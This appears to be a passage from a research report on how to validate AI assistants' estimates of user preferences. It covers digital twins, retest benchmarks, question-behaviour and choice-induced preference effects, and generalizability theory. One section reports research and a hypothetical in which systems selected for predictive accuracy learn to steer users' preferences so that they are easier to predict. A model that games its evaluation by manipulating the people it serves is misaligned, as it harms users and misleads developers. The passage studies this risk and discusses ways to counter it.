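Other researchers often cite a higher number for this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% reported for the original interview-based twins is a ratio, not the share of answers they got right. It is the twins' accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers when retested, which serves as a benchmark for how well anyone could predict them. Some papers give 86%, for twins built from both interviews and surveys. The study's revised paper leads with the raw percentages. Dividing those by the 79.5% retest figure gives 87% for interviews alone and 92% for interviews and surveys combined.

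Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of ratio in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions in three waves, covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on judgement. They built a model, or twin, of each person from most of the answers and held back 88 questions, including 40 about whether the person would buy a product at a given price. A fourth wave, about two weeks later, repeated the held-back questions. The twins' accuracy was 71.7% and people's consistency was 81.7%, so the ratio was about 88%.

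Dividing by the retest benchmark gives a prediction credit for what a guess would achieve. In the Twin-2K-500 data, random answers were 59.2% accurate, or 72% of the benchmark. Random guessing does so well partly because the scoring gives partial credit. A prediction of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 83% accurate if the person answered 5. A fairer measure starts from the guess:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

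The next table applies this to both studies. The baseline is the most common answer to each question in Park and colleagues' study, and random guessing in Toubia and colleagues' study.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Share of retest benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park: most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Park: demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Park: interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
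| Park: interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Toubia: random guessing | 59.2% | 72% | 0% |
| Toubia: twins | 71.7% | 88% | 56% |

Always guessing the most common answer gets 75% of the way to a person's own consistency. The interview twins close 50% of the remaining gap from that baseline, but 77% of the gap from random guessing, which matched 35% of the survey answers. The most common answer is the better baseline for judging knowledge of an individual because, as in the own-versus-other comparison, it removes credit for knowing what people in general say. The 56% for Twin-2K-500 is generous because its baseline doesn't account for what most people prefer.

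The other problem is that the retest benchmark is not a true ceiling. Suppose a traveller picks the quiet room with probability p every time, with no connection between one choice and the next. Two of her choices match if she picks the quiet room both times or the cheap room both times, so

chance of a match = p² + (1 − p)²

If her choices match 80% of the time, the probability p that she picks the quiet room is (1 + √(2 × 0.8 − 1)) / 2, or about .89. Always predicting the quiet room would therefore be right 89% of the time, which is more often than her own choices match. A slip on either occasion can spoil a match between two of her choices, but a prediction is compared with only one choice. A model with 80% accuracy would equal the retest benchmark and still be nine points below the best possible accuracy.

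The 89% limit assumes she is equally firm about every question. If she is certain about 60% of the questions and answers the rest at random, her answers on a retest will also match 80% of the time, but nobody could predict more than 80% of them. For choices between two options with independent errors, 80% agreement on a retest means the limit on prediction is between 80% and 89%.

Memory can make the benchmark too high. A traveller who answers by tossing a coin, remembers her answer and repeats it two weeks later will look perfectly consistent, although nobody could have predicted her first answer more than half the time. If she really changes her mind between surveys, the benchmark understates how predictable she was on the first day. Park and colleagues found that people were more consistent over two weeks than in earlier studies that repeated the same survey every two years. They expected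 this because attitudes have less time to change in two weeks, but memory may also contribute.

Researchers can avoid both problems by using correlations, which they can correct for noise with the attenuation formula. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of .64 between the best twins' answers and those of the people they represent, or .74 after correcting for noise in both. If the twins had captured everything stable in people's answers, the corrected figure would be close to 1.

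### The same people in nineteen new studies

Many of the held-back questions in Twin-2K-500 came from famous experiments that a language model may have read about. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same participants to take part in 19 further studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and news. These produced 164 outcomes, many from questions that no one had published before. The researchers compared the full twins with models that knew less:

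| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .20 |
| Demographics only | .746 | .15 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 |
| No model, random answers | .629 | .00 |

Hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over demographics alone, which could easily be chance. The correlation improved more clearly, but at .20 it is still low. Noise in people's answers can't explain most of the shortfall. Even if random error caused half the variation between people's answers, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about .28.

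The correlation can rise without accuracy improving because it ignores the overall level of the answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both and be off by one point each time. A twin given more information might predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show who feels less in control.

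The correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, and they point out that Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that predicts this for everybody gets a high correlation across questions for nearly everyone without distinguishing one person from another. This helps explain how demographics alone could reach .73 for personality in the earlier table, even though the model's average error was no smaller than it would be from predicting the sample average for every person.

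The paper's title refers to five ways the twins distorted the people they represented. Their answers varied less than the real participants' answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They also relied on stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by .13 from those of the demographics-only models, but by .25 from the participants' own answers. Twins were more accurate for participants with more education and income and with moderate political views, so a system built this way would serve some users worse than others. They also tended to express more trust in people and technology than the participants did. Finally, they were too rational. Their factual knowledge was close to perfect, and their answers reflected strong numerical reasoning more often than the participants' answers did.

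Twins can avoid these faults. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, twins built from both interviews and surveys matched their own person's survey answers 73% of the time and the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Twins built from demographics matched the person 61% of the time and the model 75% of the time. The newer language model may account for part of the improvement, but the test was also easier in one respect, because the twins predicted answers to attitude questions after reading the person's answers to other questions in the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues tested twins on new subjects.

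Presenting the same answers to the model in different ways has changed its accuracy only slightly so far. Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen combinations of language models and formats, and accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 71.9%. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted 100 participants' answers into their background, their way of making decisions, and their preferences and priorities. This raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the part about preferences, and it appeared mainly in questions about buying products. That fits the finding on risk that measures agree better when they concern the same area of life.

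### Matching the average without knowing the person

A company might accept these limits if it wanted twins only to save on surveys. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls twins statistically substitutable if adding them to a study with fewer human participants can produce an estimate of a human quantity at least as precise as the full study's, without introducing bias.

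This depends on the correlation between twins' and people's answers, after subtracting the average for each experimental condition. Matching the average is not enough, because shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged but remove any information about individuals. If the correlation is ρ, even unlimited twin predictions can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at most about ρ². Making up for a missing tenth of the participants therefore requires ρ above √0.1, or about .32, and replacing half of them requires ρ above .71.

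Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation ρ for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500. The median was .03 and the highest was .26, so none reached the level needed to replace even a tenth of the participants. In one experiment, people's choices depended on whether the question described the outcomes as gains or as losses. The twins reproduced this framing effect fairly well, with a difference of 0.94 standard deviations against 0.76 for people, but ρ was only .003, so their answers showed almost nothing about which people respond more to the wording. In the experiment with the highest ρ, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

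These experiments are a hard test of whether knowing about a person helps predict her answers, because psychologists designed them to reveal errors that most people make, and her personality may have little to do with how she responds. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, in which a person's own party is directly relevant. Across their tests, newer models and fuller descriptions improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants needed.

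### Why a simulated user is not an outside check

Simulated users are useful for testing whether a system can recover known preferences. It may be a bigger step than it seems to substitute one for the traveller herself and count its choices as an independent measure of her preferences.

The system and the simulated user may get their answers from the same source. Suppose a traveller tells the assistant that she takes holidays to rest, and the assistant's language model infers that she will pay extra for quiet. A second copy of the model, given the same information and asked to play the traveller, books the quiet room for the same reason. The two agree because the model associates rest with quiet, but the real traveller sleeps soundly anywhere and would rather spend her money on dinner. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the inference and the simulated choice share method variance, and simulating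 more choices would only repeat the same assumption.

The study by Peng and colleagues suggests that this influence can be strong. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by .18 from those of a model that knew nothing about the person, and by .25 from the person's own. Over 500 real answers did not outweigh the language model's defaults. An assistant built on a similar model would probably predict such twins better than it predicts people, because it shares their defaults. Using a different company's model for the simulated user should help, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

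Simulated users can also be easier to model than people. In one Twin-2K-500 task, participants repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come up. The best strategy is to guess the likelier outcome every time. All the simulated twins did this, but only about 30% of the people did. A system that assumes its users choose sensibly and consistently will look better when tested on twins like these than on people.

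A developer could ask the simulated user about the same rooms in another format, to copy the convergent test that researchers use with people. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, show why that is unsafe. They gave six language models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. Another compared two items with listed prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change for the person to like both offers equally. If one set of dollar values lies behind the answers, then

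required price change = (value of second item − its price) − (value of first item − its price)

In an invented example, a model estimates separately that a person would value a noisy room at $150 and a quiet room at $180. The rooms cost $120 and $170, so the noisy room is worth $30 more than its price and the quiet room $10 more. The quiet room would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's estimate from a direct comparison is that the quiet room could cost $15 more and be equally attractive, the two estimates differ by $35 and favor different rooms.

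Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation in the models' replies. They also let each item have any value, without assuming a formula for how features add up. For five of the six models, no set of values fitted the answers in any of the nine combinations of subject and description. For the sixth, the fit failed in four of the nine. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave detectably different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite items in 2% to 13%. Errors were largest for hotels, between 19% and 45% of the typical price even with the best-fitting values, though the hotel questions also differed in design from the others.

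*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other studies that similarly found that language models' choices changed with how the models were asked and often failed to carry over to other tasks.

People also contradict themselves between formats, for example when they choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their audit can't show whether language models are less consistent than people. Even if the two were similarly inconsistent, a simulated user would be a fair substitute only if its answers conflicted about the same rooms, and in the same direction, as those of the traveller it represents. Otherwise, a developer who sees an estimate fail in the second format can't tell whether the estimate is wrong about the traveller or the language model has changed its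 answer.

Ford and colleagues propose asking the people who supply the descriptions both kinds of question. That would show how well each format recovers the values people state for themselves. If the researchers also recorded which rooms these people later booked, they could see whether the format that best matches their statements also best predicts their bookings.

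## Does eliciting preferences change the later choices used to check them?

Asking someone about her preferences may change the later choices used to check an estimate of them. Suppose an assistant asks a traveller twelve questions about busy roads, then correctly predicts 80% of the hotels she books afterwards. A developer would probably conclude that the assistant understood her, even though the questions may have made her think about noise when she booked. If so, her bookings would agree with the estimate partly because the questioning had changed them. A delayed retest, or any other check made after the questioning, would not detect this for as long as the influence lasted.

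How serious this problem is depends on how much questions and choices affect what people do later. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, mainly on health behaviour, consumer goods and political opinions.

### Questions about a behaviour can change it

Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, describe an experiment in which asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. They pooled 116 tests of the effect, on topics including health, shopping and giving blood, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who was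 asked would do more of the behaviour than about 59% of the people who were not.

Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found a much smaller effect in 43 randomised trials. In six of these, the researchers had preregistered the trial, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance and so could not easily pick the most favourable outcome afterwards. Those six trials showed no effect:

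| Set of trials | Number | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues: all behaviours | 116 | 0.24 |
| Miles and colleagues: health behaviours | 43 | 0.06 |
| Miles and colleagues: low risk of bias | 22 | 0.07 |
| Miles and colleagues: not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 |
| Miles and colleagues: preregistered | 6 | −0.02 |

The preregistered trials included 59,053 people, more than half of the total. Miles and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. In a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded that the case for using the effect in public health is "currently limited".

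The lower figures may still understate the effect in a conversation. The largest preregistered trial sent a questionnaire with a letter about bowel cancer screening. Field trials of this kind often count everyone who received the questions, whether or not they answered, whereas a traveller talking to an assistant does answer. Some single studies also report lasting effects. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites one in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later. In *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, overweight and obese people who had filled in a questionnaire reported 0.20 standard deviations more physical activity three months later. Given the publication bias, single positive results are weak evidence about the usual size of the effect.

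The effect of asking also depends on the behaviour. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable, and in the trials Miles and colleagues reviewed, the effect was 0.50 for flossing but 0.04 for screening. Few people feel they ought to book a quiet room, so asking about hotels may influence later choices less than asking about flossing.

These trials measured whether people did more of something on average. An assistant's developer instead needs to know whether questioning people makes their choices match their estimated preferences more often. In an invented example, half of a site's travellers prefer quiet rooms and half prefer cheap ones, and each books the kind she prefers 65% of the time. After talking to the assistant, each books it 80% of the time. Quiet rooms make up half of all bookings before and after, so a trial that counted them would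 show no effect. Yet correct estimates of the travellers' preferences now match 80% of their bookings instead of 65%.

One explanation of the question-behaviour effect predicts this pattern. A question may bring an existing attitude to mind, so that people act on it more often. Wood and colleagues cite studies in which questions made people with negative attitudes towards a behaviour less likely to do it, although their own analysis gave this explanation little support. If the explanation holds for hotels, the traveller's preference hasn't changed, but the check would still overstate how well the estimate predicts the bookings she would have made without the conversation.

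### Do people come to like what they choose?

When an assistant asks a traveller to choose between rooms, the choice itself may also change her preferences, because people seem to like things more after choosing them. The classic evidence comes from the free-choice experiment, which Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something with attractive features and relieve the discomfort by deciding that they like it less.

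Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment can produce this result even when people's preferences never change. In an invented example, a traveller rates two rooms 7 out of 10, but her ratings are noisy, and on average she would give one room 6.5 and the other 7.5. She chooses the room she likes better 80% of the time. When she rates the rooms again, her ratings average 6.5 and 7.5. If she chose the room she likes better, its rating has risen by half a point and the rejected room's has fallen by half a point, so the chosen room has gained one point relative to the rejected one. If she chose the other room, the chosen room has lost one point relative to the rejected one. On average, the chosen room appears to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, although her preferences stayed the same.

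Chen and Risen tested their argument with 80 students and 15 art prints. Each student ranked the prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, but their prints had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, which a later choice cannot have caused. The difference, 0.45 places, estimates the effect of choosing. The variation among students gives this estimate a standard error of about 0.67, so the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a place or more.

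Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the mathematical proof behind the argument fails in general, because stable preferences can also make the items appear to move closer together. The proof holds when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agreed that the classic design is flawed, and researchers have since developed better ones. In one, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second. Their choices could not reflect their tastes, yet they came to like the destinations they thought they had chosen.

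*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) pooled four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review of uncorrected studies had found 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change how much people say they like things, but by less than psychologists once thought.

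It is less certain whether eliciting people's preferences changes what they later choose. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large preregistered experiment with gambles for real money. Participants first chose between a gamble and an alternative that was randomly assigned to be obviously better or obviously worse, so chance determined whether they took or rejected the gamble. Later they chose between the same gamble and a new one, where neither was obviously better. They picked the original gamble about equally often whether they had previously taken or rejected it. This is evidence against the idea that choosing alone creates a preference. But a question about quiet and price involves a tradeoff, and the experiment did not test the effect of choices like that.

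The evidence on how long the change lasts is also mixed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older studies. In one, altered ratings of books held steady for half an hour. In the other, altered ratings of jobs returned to normal within 90 minutes. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports that people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had chosen three years earlier. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result because the comparison choices were made three years after the others and may have differed from them in noise, and because the study's researchers reported no significant difference between the two conditions at the three-year point.

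### Answers people never gave

Assistants often summarise what they have learned. If an assistant mistakenly tells the traveller that quiet matters more to her than price, she may accept this as her own view. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their answers, suggest that this is possible. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey about moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

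During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) altered voters' answers to a political survey so that the answers seemed to support the other side. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018) report from two experiments that such false feedback, together with the reasons people make up to explain it, can cause lasting changes in attitudes.

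Memory can change along with attitudes. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people later misremembered 70% of the answers that researchers had switched without their noticing, nearly always in the direction of the switch. They misremembered 19% of the unaltered answers. A traveller who wants to be consistent in a delayed retest may therefore match the assistant's summary instead of her original answers.

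These effects have limits. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident about altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily". All these studies used deliberate deception, so an honest assistant that invites corrections should cause fewer errors of this kind.

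Showing people a prediction can also influence the answer meant to test it. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked users of a film site to re-rate films while seeing predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. The new ratings moved in the same direction as the altered predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in the laboratory experiments of *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* If a booking site tells the traveller that a room is a 95% match and then asks her to rate it, her rating is poor evidence that the match was good.

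Recent experiments with conversational assistants show that helping people is hard to separate from influencing them. Popowski and colleagues tested interviews that often led to social media feeds people preferred, but the interviews also seem to have lowered people's ratings of their earlier feeds. If the researchers had used those ratings to check an estimate, the interview would have affected the result. They could have tested whether the influence lasted by recording which feed people still used a month later and comparing them with people who had no interview.

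### Observing bookings before and after the questions

A developer can measure how the questions affect later choices by randomly assigning whether travellers make their unprompted choices before or after answering them. In an invented example, 1,200 travellers each book one hotel between March and May. The site randomly divides them into three groups of 400. It doesn't show travellers their preference estimates or use the estimates to sort hotels.

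| Group | Start of March | March to May | Start of June | Bookings the estimate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned first | Preference questions | Booking | Nothing | 80% |
| Questioned afterwards | Nothing | Booking | Preference questions | 65% |
| Neutral questions first | Neutral questions | Booking | Preference questions | 66% |

Questions asked in June can't have influenced a booking made in April, so the 65% measures how well the estimate fits choices unaffected by the questions. The extra 15 points suggest that the questions influenced later bookings. With one booking per traveller, the standard error of the gap is about three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more travellers. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, such as 65% against 68%, the site would need about 3,900 in each group.

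The neutral questions might be about luggage or airport transfers. They test whether any conversation with the assistant would have had the same effect, perhaps by making people book more carefully and so follow their preferences more closely. If the estimates had fitted 78% of bookings in the group asked neutral questions, extra care could have explained most of the gap. They fitted 66%, so the questions about quiet and price are a more likely cause.

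Preferences also drift when no one asks about them. Since people's willingness to take risks can vary from day to day, an estimate should predict a booking from last week better than one from last year. If a site compared bookings from the year before a session with bookings from the week after, drift could look like an effect of the questions. In the illustration, every booking falls within about three months before or after the questions, so random drift should lower the 80% and the 65% by similar amounts.

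Changes in a consistent direction are harder to deal with. Someone who takes several trips in spring may learn what she likes, and her answers in June may describe her better than her answers in March would have. That would raise the 65% and hide some of the influence.

The groups also differ because the travellers questioned in June can remember what they booked. One who remembers paying extra for a quiet room may infer that she cares about quiet, and say so. The estimate would then fit her booking well for a reason unrelated to how well the questions work, and the 15-point gap would understate the influence. But a traveller who remembers sleeping badly in a cheap room in April may tell the assistant in June that quiet matters most. The estimate would then fail to predict her April booking, although the questions didn't change her mind. If this happened often, the gap would overstate the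 influence.

The developer can learn more by comparing bookings equally far in time from the questions. If the gap were 25 points for bookings within a month of the session and five points for bookings two to three months away, the influence would be fading, as expected if the questions had only brought noise to mind temporarily. A gap that stayed at 15 points would suggest a more lasting change.

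Neither result shows that the questioning harmed anyone, and helping people form an opinion can be useful. A first-time traveller may learn from the conversation that hotels on busy roads are noisy, book a quiet one and be glad they did. But a developer who reports 80% as the assistant's accuracy at discovering what people already wanted would be overstating that accuracy.

### When the check becomes a training target

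So far the influence has been accidental, but it may become systematic if developers train an assistant to score well on the check. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, illustrate the general problem with a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, and a score that measures only accuracy rewards both equally.

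The researchers built a simple test of whether a learning program takes the second route. The program has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training, which corrects each error as it occurs, almost never led programs to exploit this. The researchers then added a second layer of training that ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Although the measure of success was the same, programs now often made a worse prediction in one round to get an easier task in the next.

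The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. The second layer of training made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When programs of equal accuracy were compared, this extra change appeared only in those that were right more than 60% of the time. The result shows that a method of selecting programs can reward influence that the programs' ordinary training ignores. We can't infer from it how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the influence of articles into the simulation.

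An assistant that picks questions only for their expected information gain isn't rewarded for influencing the traveller. But its developer may try many versions, keep those whose estimates best predict later bookings, and build the next versions from them. In a hypothetical example, one version asks balanced questions and predicts 70% of bookings. Another spends longer on stories about sleepless nights, leads many travellers to choose quiet rooms, and predicts 80%. The developer keeps the second version, perhaps without knowing why it scores better.

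Making the check stricter would not solve this. If the developer scores bookings made the next day, a version can gain from an influence that lasts one day. If the developer waits six months and also requires agreement with a rating form, a version can gain only from an influence that lasts six months and affects both the bookings and the ratings. The stricter check therefore excludes superficial steering but rewards the kind that changes people most. Agreement between independent channels is good evidence about a system, but much weaker if the system was trained to produce that agreement.

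Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating programs between groups of users, so that no program would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated news service.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses a model of how people's preferences change to predict how a recommender would shift them before it is released. It then penalises the recommender for moving users too far from a standard of safe change, such as their initial preferences or the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty kept users' preferences much closer to these standards. Real people's preferences can't be observed directly, so the researchers propose judging the model by how well it predicts behaviour. The method also depends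 on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which, like any model of a user, may be wrong.

Choosing the standard is difficult because a person's values can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this mathematically by letting a person's reward function, the rule that scores each outcome for her, change in response to what the system does. The same outcome can then have two scores. Suppose a room four points quieter costs $40 more, and a conversation raises what the traveller would pay for each point of quietness from $5 to $12. Booking the quieter room leaves her $20 worse off by her original values (4 × 5 − 40) but $8 better off by her new ones (4 × 12 − 40).

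If a system is judged by her new values, it can improve its score by changing them. Judging it only by her original values would count the booking as a mistake even if she had good reasons to change her mind. The 2024 paper compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences can change. Each one either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. They often favour removing the incentive, because people should be free to respond to good arguments and evidence.

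### What unquestioned users can show

Until June, two of the three groups in the booking illustration have answered no preference questions. If quiet rooms make up 50% of their bookings and 60% of the bookings of travellers questioned in March, the questioning raised the share of quiet-room bookings by ten percentage points. This comparison uses nobody's answers, so memories of past stays can't distort it. But it would miss an effect that moved equal numbers of people towards and away from quiet rooms.

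To help with that case, the site can use bookings from the previous year to predict what each traveller will book in the spring if she keeps to her habits. Suppose those predictions are right for 70% of the travellers who were not questioned. If they are right for only 60% of the questioned travellers, the conversation moved people away from their habits. If they are right for 78%, it probably made people follow their existing tastes more closely. The assistant's own estimate could have fitted later bookings better in both cases, so that fit alone would not show whether the conversation created a new preference or strengthened an old one.

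A developer who needs a training target could score estimates on bookings that travellers made before the conversation. The conversation can't change those bookings, so steering travellers' choices would not raise the score. But the assistant could still score well just by asking people what they booked last time, and the bookings would then no longer be a separate check. The assistant would also earn no credit for helping first-time travellers, who have no earlier bookings to predict.

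All these comparisons should account for people who leave. In the simulated news service, users whose interests didn't match the top articles became less likely to return, and eventually one type of user made up nearly the whole audience. An assistant's measured accuracy could rise in the same way. Suppose it correctly predicts 50% of bookings for 100 travellers and 75% for another 300, or about 69% overall. If the first 100 get annoyed and book elsewhere, the figure rises to 75%, even though the assistant hasn't learned anything or changed anyone's preferences. The site can't see those travellers' later bookings, but it can report how many people left each group.

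## What a pattern of disagreement reveals, and what to do about it

A traveller tells her assistant that quiet matters most, then books a room above a bar. The questions may have influenced her answer, or she may have clicked the wrong button, changed her mind or been spending her employer's money. One booking isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but observations in several formats and on several dates often are, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

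### Seven explanations and how to tell them apart

| Explanation | Pattern across formats and dates | Nearest rival, and what would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Misses go in both directions in every format and on every date. Averaging many choices shrinks them. | Dependence on context. Sort the misses by type of trip: random error leaves no pattern. |
| Wrong model | The estimate misses on the same kinds of room on every date, even in the original format once the questions cover those rooms. | Dependence on context. Ask about those rooms for one type of trip only: a wrong model still misses. |
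| Dependence on context | Answers and bookings agree for the same type of trip and differ between types, on every date. | A channel measuring something else. Ask about work trips and compare the answers with work bookings: they should now agree. |
| Change over time | Every format moves the same way, and recent evidence predicts best. | Random error. Repeat the questions after a week and after six months: only real change grows with the wait. |
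| Influence of the questioning | The estimate fits bookings made soon after the session better than bookings made before it or long after it. | Change over time. Compare with a random group that answered no questions: ordinary change would appear there too. |
| Answers given to please | Answers lean towards whatever sounds good on every date, but private choices don't. | A channel measuring something else. Ask anonymously: the lean should shrink. |
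| A channel measuring something else | One channel gives stable results that disagree with the others and follow some other quantity, such as a budget. | Dependence on context. Change that quantity: if her employer raises its price limit and she moves to quiet rooms, her bookings were measuring the limit. |

Data from two channels on two dates can shorten this list. In an invented example, a positive score means the traveller would take the quiet room in a standard comparison, and a negative score means she would take the cheap one. If her dialogue and her bookings both score 0.5 in March and −0.1 in September, her taste has probably changed. If the dialogue scores 0.5 both times and the bookings score −0.1 both times, a general change in taste is unlikely, and so is random error if each score averages many choices. The other explanations remain possible, including an influence that returns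 with each conversation and fades before she books.

Some of the remaining checks take little effort. Sorting past bookings by type of trip requires no new data, and an anonymous question takes a minute. But a randomised comparison with unquestioned users requires thousands of people. Several explanations may be true at once, which makes it even more important to predict the pattern in advance.

### Dividing disagreement by its source

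Diagnosing one traveller in this way takes more data than most users will provide. But a developer with data from many users can estimate how large each kind of disagreement usually is. The standard method is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues began publishing in 1963. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test developers, still lists it as one of three prominent theories of measurement.

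Older theories treat measurement error as a single quantity, while generalizability theory divides it by source. For preferences measured through several channels on several dates, a simplified version is

score = average + person + channel + occasion + person-by-channel + person-by-occasion + error

The person term is how much this user wants quiet in general. The channel term raises or lowers everyone's score in one channel, and the occasion term does the same for one date. The person-by-channel term is how far this user departs from her general level in one channel, beyond the shift everyone shows there. The person-by-occasion term is anything that shifts all her answers on one day, such as a bad night's sleep. A researcher measures the same people through the same channels on the same dates and estimates the variance of each term.

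In *Generalizability Theory*, Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain that the aim is to estimate a person's "universe score", her average over all the measurements the researcher would accept for the purpose. The researcher has to decide which measurements to accept, so a developer who accepts only bookings is estimating something different from one who accepts bookings and conversations.

In one study, two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The survivors' general anxiety had a variance of 1.84. The survivor-by-interviewer term had a variance of 1.82, because the interviewers obtained inconsistent information from different survivors. With one interviewer and one rater, the generalizability coefficient was .33, which means that about a third of the variance in survivors' relative scores reflected their general anxiety. With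 two interviewers and two raters, it rose to .56. These variances imply that with one interviewer, even an unlimited number of raters could not raise the coefficient above about .50. The sample was small, so these figures are rough.

A study of human preferences found a similar imbalance. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007), in *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, analysed how 187 people in the Netherlands valued six imaginary states of health. Participants first marked each state on a line between death and full health. Then, in two versions of a task called the time trade-off, they chose between a longer life in that state and a shorter one in full health. The main sources of variance were:

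| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Health state: some are worse for nearly everyone | 36.8% |
| Person: some people give higher values throughout | 11.1% |
| Person-by-state: personal views about particular states | 8.9% |
| Method: one method gives higher values for everyone | 1.6% |
| Person-by-method: some people score high in one method only | 17.3% |
| Error, including anything specific to one person, method and state | 23.2% |

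The choice of method mattered a great deal for individuals, but a researcher who compared only the averages would see the 1.6% and miss this. The person-by-method variance was larger than the person variance, so even with no other error, only 39% of the differences in people's general level on one method would carry over to others (11.1 / (11.1 + 17.3)). Averaging three methods would raise that to 66%, and reaching 80% would take seven.

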